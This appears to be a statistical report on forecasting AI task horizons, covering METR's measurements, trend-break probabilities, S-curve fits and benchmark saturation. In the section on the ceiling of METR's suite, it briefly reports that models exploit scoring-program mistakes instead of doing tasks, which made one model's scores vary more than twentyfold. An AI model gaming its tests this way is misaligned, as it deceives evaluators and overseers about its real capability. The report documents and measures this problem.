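The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic. Suppose that an analyst has seven yearly changes, that $s$ is 0.7 doublings, and that a decision can bear an error of a factor of four (two doublings) in either direction. She wants a 90% chance of staying within that tolerance. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so she solves

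$$1.645 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{7}} = 2$$

and gets a forecast horizon of about 2.3 years. If she required only that the *average* error stay within a factor of four, the horizon would be 6.6 years, but by then more than 40% of such forecasts would miss by more than that. A decision-maker therefore has to say how often she can afford to be wrong as well as by how much.

The figure of 2.3 years is also optimistic. The analyst has to estimate $s$ from the same seven changes. Allowing for that by replacing the normal distribution with the wider Student's *t* shortens the horizon to 1.7 years. If surprises also persist as strongly as Farmer and Lafond found, the horizon falls to 1.4 years. The table compares this case with a looser tolerance and with solar panels, for which Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes and an $s$ equivalent to about 0.2 doublings.

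| Trend and tolerance | Plain formula | With $s$ estimated from the record | With persistent surprises as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon (assumed $s$), factor of four | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Task horizon (assumed $s$), factor of ten | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Solar panel prices, factor of four | 20 years | 19 years | 12 years |

A long record of steady progress can support forecasts more than a decade ahead. Farmer and Lafond forecast solar prices to 2030 and estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more that year than in 2013. AI's trend may prove equally durable, but its record is much shorter and its yearly changes are probably much larger.

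If the ministry accepts a 10% risk of an underestimate by more than its limit, a factor of 1.9, the plain formula gives it a horizon of about 11 months, using six yearly changes and the same assumed $s$. For its two-year forecast, the risk is about one in five. The testing institute, whose limit was an overestimate by a factor of 2.6, could use the same forecast for about 22 months.

These results depend heavily on $s$, which is only assumed to be 0.7. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger surprises, and they fitted this relationship with both a straight line and a power law. For a task horizon that doubles every 207 days, the straight line implies an $s$ of about 1.4 doublings and the power law about 0.8. The analyst's plain horizon for a factor of four would then be about 9 months using the straight line or 20 months using the power law. Both figures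 are uncertain because the task horizon has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies in their data improved. The fastest of these was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months.

The formula also treats the latest measurement as exact. In January 2026, METR estimated the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If the true value were at the top of that interval, 2.3 times the estimate, the error would use up more than half of a two-doubling tolerance on the first day. Part of this error may cancel out later. Kwa and colleagues explain that a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises the estimates for all models together, so they trust the slope more than the level of any one model. This helps when forecasting what METR will measure on the same tasks, but not when forecasting what AI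 will do in a real office.

### Does the forecast beat the average?

Many people who use forecasts cannot say how much error they can tolerate, but economists have a test that doesn't require this. *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, by John Galbraith, measures a forecast's "content" much as the ecologists measure skill, but with squared errors and with the plain average as the benchmark. The content horizon is the lead time beyond which the forecast adds nothing to the average. In *Forecast content and content horizons for some important macroeconomic time series*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) note that meteorologists know well how forecast content declines with lead time, while economists have little agreed information about it.

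Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed significance tests for how far ahead forecasts remain informative. One test compares the forecasts' squared errors with the variance of the outcomes, and another checks whether higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. The analyst tests forecasts one quarter ahead, then two, and so on, and stops when she can no longer show that they contain information. They applied the tests to the average forecasts of professional economists for the G7 countries and the euro area. Forecasts of economic growth were informative only two quarters ahead on average.

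The tests assume a stationary series, one that fluctuates around a fixed average, but task horizons have no fixed average. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes is about two minutes, so the "average" forecast for April 2027 would be roughly two minutes. If the true figure turned out to be 21 hours, a forecast 600 times too high would still be closer on that scale than the average. Breitung and Knüppel point out that the usual measure of content approaches its maximum of one as data accumulate for a series without a fixed average, regardless of the forecast's quality.

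They recommend applying the tests to the changes in such a series instead of its levels. The benchmark then becomes the average rate of growth, which is the trend line. A straight-line forecast cannot beat this benchmark, so its content horizon is zero, even though it may stay within a factor of four of the true value for two years. An official therefore cannot use the test to decide how long to rely on the trend, but could use it to check whether an expert who predicts faster or slower growth than the trend knows anything useful.

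Too little AI data exists to determine reliably how far ahead forecasts remain informative. Breitung and Knüppel simulated forecasts that contained a little information one step ahead and none beyond. The correlation test correctly identified this one-step limit in 59% of simulations with 50 forecasts to check at each lead time, and in 79% with 100. The squared-error test too often detects information that isn't there. With 50 worthless forecasts from a model fitted to 200 earlier observations, it gave a false positive about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. By comparison, METR's task-horizon record had 17 state-of-the-art models in its original version and 11 in the revised version of January 2026.

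### Rival slopes from the same table

For its revised version, METR expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the task horizons of 14 models. The resulting table gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 (using the old estimates for models from before 2023), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. If two forecasts start from the same level with doubling times $D_1$ and $D_2$, where $D_1$ is the longer, they differ by a factor of $R$ after

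$$t_R = \log_2 R \times \frac{D_1 D_2}{D_1 - D_2}$$

| Doubling times compared | Differ by a factor of two after | Differ by a factor of four after |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) and 89 days (since 2024) | 163 days | 326 days |
| 131 days (since 2023) and 89 days (since 2024) | 278 days | 555 days |
| 196 days (since 2019) and 131 days (since 2023) | 395 days | 790 days |
| 165 days (old tasks) and 131 days (new tasks), both since 2023 | 636 days | 1,271 days |

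The bottom row compares METR's estimates for the same period before and after the revision. Changing the tasks and some of the models altered the slope enough to move a forecast by a factor of two in less than two years.

The gap between doubling times of 196 and 89 days matters far more. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the slower trend reaches about 19 hours after one year and the faster one about 92 hours, on opposite sides of the ministry's 40-hour threshold. An analyst can reduce the potential error by choosing a growth rate midway between the two, a doubling time of about 122 days. Whichever trend turns out to be right, her forecast would then take 652 days to be wrong by a factor of four, twice as long as if she had chosen the wrong trend.

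When Farmer and Lafond estimated slopes in their hindcasts from between 4 and 16 yearly changes, the errors fell as the record grew, about as much as one would expect if the slopes had stayed constant. If AI behaves like the technologies they studied, the analyst should give most weight to the 196-day rate. The 89-day rate is based on only about two years of data, and METR gives no interval for it. But a long record helps only if its early years still describe the current trend, and an analyst who averages over a change in slope will be slow to notice it.

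The formula can help test whether the slope stayed the same. A doubling time of 196 days is about 1.9 doublings a year, and one of 89 days is about 4.1. If the slope were still 1.9 and $s$ were 0.7, the average growth over two years would have a standard error of about 0.5 doublings a year. The observed growth would then be more than four standard errors too high, which would almost never happen by chance. If $s$ were 1.4, the gap would be a little over two standard errors, which is unusual but possible, and persistent surprises would make it less unusual still. Either the yearly surprises are much larger than the worked example assumed or the trend has changed, and in both cases the analyst's horizon of 2.3 years is too long.

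## How to estimate the chance that a trend breaks

Farmer and Lafond's error formula describes a trend whose true slope never changes, so an interval calculated from it is too narrow if the slope might change. The analyst who was 90% sure of staying within a factor of four for 2.3 years can work out roughly how much too narrow. Suppose that trend breaks, meaning lasting changes in the rate or shape of a trend, arrive once in seven years on average. Suppose also that each is as large as a change in METR's doubling time from 196 days to 89. After such a break, her forecast takes about 11 months to go wrong by a factor of four, so a break in the first 17 months will ruin it before its 2.3 years are over. The chance of a break that early, $b$, is about 18%. Ordinary noise has a 10% chance, $q$, of ruining a forecast that escapes one, so the total risk is

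$$b + (1-b)\,q = 0.18 + 0.82 \times 0.10 \approx 0.26$$

Her 90% interval therefore holds only about 74% of the time. (If she had already widened it to match the errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, she should add less than this, because some of their technologies changed course too.)

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed *break rate*, the probability per unit of time that a trend breaks. There is no agreed rate for AI, so the calculations below are illustrative.

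### From a count of breaks to a probability

The simplest method assumes that breaks come independently of one another at a constant rate $\lambda$. The probability that none comes within a time $t$ is then

$$P(\text{no break in } t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

METR's task-horizon record covers about seven years and arguably contains one break, the acceleration of 2024. At a constant rate of one break every seven years ($\lambda = 1/7$ per year), the trend has a 90% chance of continuing without a break for $t = 7\ln(1/0.9)$ years, or about 9 months.

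A single break is weak evidence of how often breaks happen, though. A seven-year record would contain exactly one break about 23% of the time if breaks came every three years on average, and about 25% of the time if they came every twenty. It is better to consider every possible rate and weight each by how well it fits the record.

Forecasters often estimate the chance that a trend breaks with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at $(S+1)/(T+2)$ after $S$ successes in $T$ trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule fails for events in continuous time because the result depends on how the time is divided into trials. If a region has had no earthquakes for ten years, treating the decade as one trial gives a probability of 2/3 that the next decade will also be quiet, while treating it as ten yearly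 trials gives 11/21.

Sevilla and Erdil avoid the problem by modelling the rate itself. They start from a prior, a weighting of the possible rates before seeing any data, and update it on $S$ events in $T$ years. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the updated weights gives

$$P(\text{no break in } t) = \left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-(S+a)}$$

where $a$ depends on the prior. A prior proportional to $1/\lambda$, which is the same whether one measures time in days or years, gives $a = 0$. For a record of fixed length, Sevilla and Erdil recommend $a = 1$, which amounts to adding one imaginary event. The Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral choice in statistics that is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, lies between them at $a = 1/2$.

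With one break in seven years, the Jeffreys prior gives 90% confidence that no break will occur for about 6 months. The other two priors give 9 months ($a=0$) and 4.5 months ($a=1$). Adding half an event or a whole one changes the estimate substantially because the record contains only one break. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula also assumes a constant rate of breaks, which is doubtful in a field that employs more researchers and spends more money every year.

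### Predicting from the age of the trend

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs only the age of the trend. If the present is a random moment in the life of something, it is equally likely to fall in any part of that life. When $t_p$ is the age so far and $t_f$ the time remaining, this leads to

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

For 90% confidence, $Y$ is one ninth. If the current trend in AI began in April 2024, it was about 30 months old in October 2026, and one ninth of that is about 3.3 months.

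Gott thought of the rule on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, according to a 2000 paper by Carlton Caves. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

The physicist Caves is unconvinced. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008), he shows that the argument holds for an object of unknown age but fails once someone knows the age. At that point, the correct probability is

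$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p \mid t_p) = \frac{\Pi\big((1+Y)\,t_p\big)}{\Pi(t_p)}$$

where $\Pi(t)$ is the prior probability that something of this kind lasts at least a time $t$. Everything therefore depends on what one knew beforehand about typical lifetimes. Gott's rule is right only for one special choice of $\Pi$, and Caves would use it only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. It implied a 10% chance that they would win by 2005, the year in which they did. Giving every team an equal chance each season would have put it at 26%.

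AI progress has identifiable time scales. Data centres take years to build, and investors can't keep increasing their spending quickly forever. This gives an analyst a reason to depart from Gott's rule, though she still has to decide whether a break is more or less likely than the rule implies.

| Method (illustrative) | 90% confidence of no break | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
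| Constant rate, one break in seven years | 9 months | 25% |
| Same count, Jeffreys prior | 6 months | 31% |
| Gott's rule, trend since April 2024 | 3.3 months | 44% |

These periods are shorter than the time until the forecast fails, because the error takes time to grow after the trend breaks. If the tolerance is a factor of four and the break is like the one assumed at the start, the error takes about 11 months to exceed the tolerance. Ignoring ordinary noise, the three methods then give 90% confidence in the forecast for about 20, 17 and 14 months. The choice of method therefore matters less when the tolerance is generous.

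The licensing ministry only needs to worry about progress that is faster than forecast, so only upward breaks matter to it. If half of all breaks were upward, the 9 months in the first row would become 18. That half is a guess, however, and the one break in METR's record was upward.

### The choice of what to count

All three methods require the analyst to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that the next one is assumed to resemble. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander applies Gott's reasoning but dates the trend from 2019, the conventional start of the era of scaling up AI models. A seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two more years. The formula does not determine the start date, so the estimate depends on which one the analyst picks. Dating the trend from 2017, which Alexander also considers, lowers the chance to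 18%, while dating it from April 2024 raises it to 44%.

Counting breaks involves similar choices. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's accuracy to its size, training data and computing power. The formulas implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computing power as the company's earlier Gopher, but was a quarter the size and trained on about four times as much text. It beat Gopher on most tests.

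An analyst forecasting the size of models would have to count this as a break, because developers changed how they used their computing power. Someone forecasting what models can do would have much less reason to count it as one. Models kept improving with more computing power, and the correction reduced the amount needed for a given improvement.

Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. That broke a pattern in which each major GPT model took more than the last. Yet capability kept rising: METR put GPT-5's task horizon at 214 minutes, compared with 121 for o3. A forecast based on computing power can therefore fail even when one based on test results does not.

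Ege Erdil thinks that the breaks that matter most concern which tasks AI can do at all. His *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) describes two extrapolations that went wrong. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, and deep learning soon disproved this. Economists then came to see AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but stopped fitting once models began to write text and code. A table of AI's abilities published in 2016 included neither programming nor mathematics.

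Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some degree. For forecasts beyond a few years, though, he advises against anchoring even on the current rate of progress. He would start from a task's difficulty, using the computing power and data that a human brain needs as a guide. A rule about skills that AI does not yet have should therefore use his broader reference class, while someone buying test tasks for next year can use METR's.

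The result depends heavily on how many past breaks the analyst counts. With the Jeffreys prior and a seven-year record, counting no breaks gives 90% confidence that the trend will hold for about 20 months. That period falls to 6 months with one break and to two and a half months with three (the 2024 acceleration, Chinchilla and GPT-5). For the task horizon itself, the realistic count is zero or one, so the analyst has to decide whether the 2024 acceleration really happened.

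### The acceleration of 2024

The best evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight possible curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the data before an early cut-off date and scored its predictions of later releases, mainly those in the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test.

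They did this for four measures: the logarithm of METR's task horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted poorly. Across those three, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for ordinary models and for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

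The apparent acceleration fits a known change in how developers work. In late 2024 they began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. They also let models use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines on any single measure, so the new growth rate is uncertain. The test was also less strict than it looks, because Epoch's researchers knew about the apparent acceleration when they chose the curves.

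WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration. Still, the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may have sped up much less in other kinds of work.

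A sceptic could attribute the acceleration to the tests. If the easy tasks in a test suite separate strong models from weak ones poorly and the hard tasks separate them well, a model that improves at a steady pace will gain points slowly at first and quickly later, and the chart will show an acceleration. Test designers have also written many new mathematics and coding problems since 2024, just as developers began to train models for such problems. These effects could distort both METR's and Epoch's measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

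The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

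Frontier models passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, which seems to support the sceptic, but the flat stretch alone cannot explain the acceleration in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR assumes a straight line across the flat stretch, so its figures follow ability more closely than true task length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. However, their ability scores cannot rule out the sceptic's other argument, because they assume that every task separates strong and weak models equally well.

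Progress beyond the flat stretch offers a rough check. METR estimated a task horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Over this range, which is well above 30 minutes, the horizon doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run doubling time of 196 days. Both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, so this is only supporting evidence.

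A real acceleration in programming and mathematics seems more likely than a pure artefact, because it fits a known change in training and showed up in predictions of later data. Its size and its reach into other work are much less certain. For a policy about AI coding or hacking, it makes sense to count one break and use the 6 months.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so the next break may be a gradual levelling-off. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, an S-shape with a ceiling $K$ and an inflection point $t_0$, after which growth slows:

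$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before $t_0$, this is almost identical to the exponential $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$. Dividing the one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{logistic}}{\text{exponential}} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}$$

At a tenth of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is still half the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it, so measuring a single model could not reveal a gap that size. Two doubling times after the inflection, the gap is a factor of five and much easier to see. At AI's recent rates, that means waiting six months to a year after growth has begun to slow.

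Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 frontier models and found that the inflection had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. However, they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in logarithms. When errors are measured in minutes, predicting three minutes for GPT-2 instead of two seconds adds only about 9 to the squared error, while missing a recent model by 20 minutes adds 400. The S-curve therefore has the lower error mainly because it follows the last few models closely. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve on the same data they used to fit it.

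A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. Models around the June 2025 inflection had task horizons of roughly two hours, so the implied ceiling is about four hours. METR later estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Alexander lists the paper first among cases where forecasters predicted too early that an S-curve would flatten. In the others, official forecasters repeatedly expected growth in solar power to level off, and the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates would slow.

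Ge and colleagues propose a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. When one technology begins to level off, the next can keep capability growing, so a long exponential may be a chain of S-curves. Alexander describes the airspeed record similarly. Each new kind of engine took over from the last, as jets did from propellers, until nobody had a good enough reason to build a faster one. On this account, AI progress will slow unless a breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives in time.

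Ge and colleagues put the inflection point for basic language models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast and METR's stay close until about July 2026 and then diverge. METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before the two forecasts diverge, so it cannot show which was right.

The statistician Jonas Moss (2026) similarly found, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that four shapes for the growth of ability fit METR's results about equally well. One was a straight line, which means exponential growth of the task horizon, two accelerated, and one levelled off. The straight line reaches a task horizon of one month in September 2028, and the faster of the accelerating curves does so in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the gap between them widens from ten months to more than two and a half years. The levelling curve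 almost never reaches even one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the data barely constrained that date.

An analyst who reports only the best-fitting curve's interval hides most of the disagreement between curves. Moss's interval for when the straight line reaches one month runs from March 2028 to May 2029, which excludes the central dates of both accelerating curves. He thinks even his intervals are too narrow, because he had to treat the human task times as exact.

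### Possible causes of the next break

A count of past breaks leaves out what people know about the present. Most proposed reasons for a slowdown concern resources that developers cannot keep increasing at the current rate. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, applies this argument to reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, developers could increase the compute spent on it much faster than their total supply of chips. Once that share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicts that the task horizon will return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still make the task horizon about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

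According to the same post, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer on each question. This source of gains would also run out, since every further gain makes each answer more expensive. The post notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has disputed Ord's argument.

Limits on total computing power should take longer to matter. In 2024 Epoch examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computers. It judged that training runs 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and expected electricity and chips to be the tightest constraints. *METR Time Horizons* identifies money as a constraint, because scaling at the present rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

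AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress. The post estimates that at the 2024–25 pace, models would have task horizons of about six months by early 2028, enough to make research inside AI companies roughly twice as fast. Progress would then accelerate further. The 2028 estimate extrapolates the fast trend, so an earlier slowdown would also delay this speed-up. The amount of research work AI does is also an imperfect guide to how fast research advances. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, writing code faster will help only a little.

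These causes have rough dates, so the break rate is unlikely to be constant. The first formula still works if $\lambda$ can vary over time:

$$P(\text{no break in } t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t \lambda(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose an analyst keeps the rate of one break in seven years for unforeseen causes and adds a 30% chance that the gains from reinforcement learning run out within the next year. The probability of a year without a break falls from 87% to 61%, and the period for which she can be 90% confident that no break will occur falls from 9 months to 2.5. The 30% is a judgement, but so is the constant rate's assumption that the next seven years will resemble the last seven. She can state the 30% openly and revise it when new results come in.

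## When the measure gives out before the trend does

New results can correct a forecast only while people can still measure the quantity it predicts. Suppose an analyst predicts a task horizon of 63 hours for April 2027. If no test can distinguish 63 hours from 20 by then, nobody will know whether she was right. If testers have replaced their tasks, a model that scores 63 hours on the new ones might have scored 40 on the old ones. In either case, officials could not use the forecast even if progress matched it exactly.

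Most benchmarks eventually become too easy to measure further progress. The essay *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how the AI models of 2035 will score, because tests hard enough for those models do not exist yet. METR's method partly avoids this problem by using human working time, a unit that has no upper limit and carries over from one test to the next. However, any given set of tasks can still only measure capability up to a certain level.

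### The ceiling of METR's suite

To estimate a model's task horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, its horizon lies beyond nearly all the data, and the estimate depends on how the fitted curve continues where there are no results.

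METR reached this limit in May 2026, when it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". It added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A result of "at least 16 hours" rules out a forecast of eight hours, but it fits forecasts of 20 and 200 hours equally well.

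Cheating makes the top of the scale even less certain. Models sometimes exploit a mistake in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs by hand and rescore them. In June 2026 METR estimated the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is as much as the task horizon would grow in 20 months at a doubling time of 131 days. The licensing ministry could not tell from these results whether the model was above its 40-hour threshold.

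Other benchmark suites are also becoming too easy to measure new models well. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers questions that a model answers without first writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. The usual S-curve no longer fitted well, so the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with longer task times to get a rough estimate of the model's time horizon.

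### New tasks change old results

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Although the models had not changed, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. GPT-5's lead over the later GPT-4 version grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9.

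METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for a better suite. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old ones. Someone who wants to score a forecast from early 2025 therefore has no complete series of estimates from a single set of tasks. They also can't convert old figures into new ones with a single factor, because the revision moved some models up and others down.

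In March 2026 METR also fixed a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The fix lowered its estimates of recent models' task horizons by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cautions that modelling choices such as regularization affect the results more as the task suite saturates, meaning that the best models complete nearly all of its tasks.

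METR published its next update in November 2026 as a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week and that the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If these reports are right, METR was again able to place the best models on its scale about six months after warning that they exceeded it.

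Longer tasks only partly help in checking an old forecast. An analyst who started from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and assumed a doubling time of 207 days would have predicted about 10 hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. A working week is about four times that. Faster progress probably explains much of the difference, but some may come from changes to METR's tasks, which it has revised at least twice since the forecast. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run o3 on the newest tasks.

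### Does task length measure difficulty?

A forecast in hours also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, tested this assumption by giving every task a difficulty of its own:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that AI model $j$ completes task $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, and $\theta_i$ is the task's difficulty. Difficulty depends on the time $T_i$ a human takes through a curve $f$, which can bend but never decreases (METR's is a straight line). $\xi$ is a shift shared by a family of similar tasks, and $\varepsilon$ is a shift specific to one task.

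The analysis also allowed for the tendency of repeated runs of one model on one task to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so rerunning a model on the same task adds less evidence than running it on a new one.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by holding back a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the results on them. Their model was more accurate than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, with task horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two methods nearly agreed. How long a task takes a human is therefore a good guide to its difficulty over most of the range METR's tasks cover, and the paper gives little reason to doubt the recent figures on that account.

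It warns forecasters that $f$ may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If $f$ flattens again, a small gain in ability will multiply the task horizon, and if $f$ steepens, a large gain will hardly change the horizon. Either way, a forecast in hours could be wrong even if ability grew exactly as expected. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots of this relationship next to the task horizons, and METR's November update has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

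The paper assumes that METR measured human times well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines that assumption by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the task horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's hardest tasks had gone to its strongest testers, which could distort the doubling time as well. This is one person's analysis, with code written mostly by AI, but it agrees with Kwa and colleagues that the trend's slope is more certain than its level. The level matters most to the licensing ministry, which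 can tolerate an underestimate by a factor of only 1.9.

Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another, since a small step in score may reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. If he is right, a tolerance such as "a factor of four" has no fixed meaning. Human time was supposed to provide the missing unit, but the flat stretch shows that it does so imperfectly. Analysts can correct for the bend where data exist, but they have no data beyond the longest tasks, so Lewis's objection holds there.

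### Faulty questions and short lives

Few benchmarks stay useful for as long as a law stays in force. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks "often saturate within two years of release", and that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data. A model trained on those questions can score well without having the skill they are meant to test.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that Kwa and colleagues used to check their trend, had both leaked questions and faulty scoring. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. The automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59% of these, or about 82 of the full 500, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and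 concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. An analyst who saw scores level off in the eighties could easily have mistaken faulty scoring for a slowdown in AI.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had errors too. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, presented a corrected set of 43 problems, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, about 14 months after Tier 4's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Anyone who had forecast a score for mid-2026 would also have had to decide which version counted.

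### Test tasks and real work

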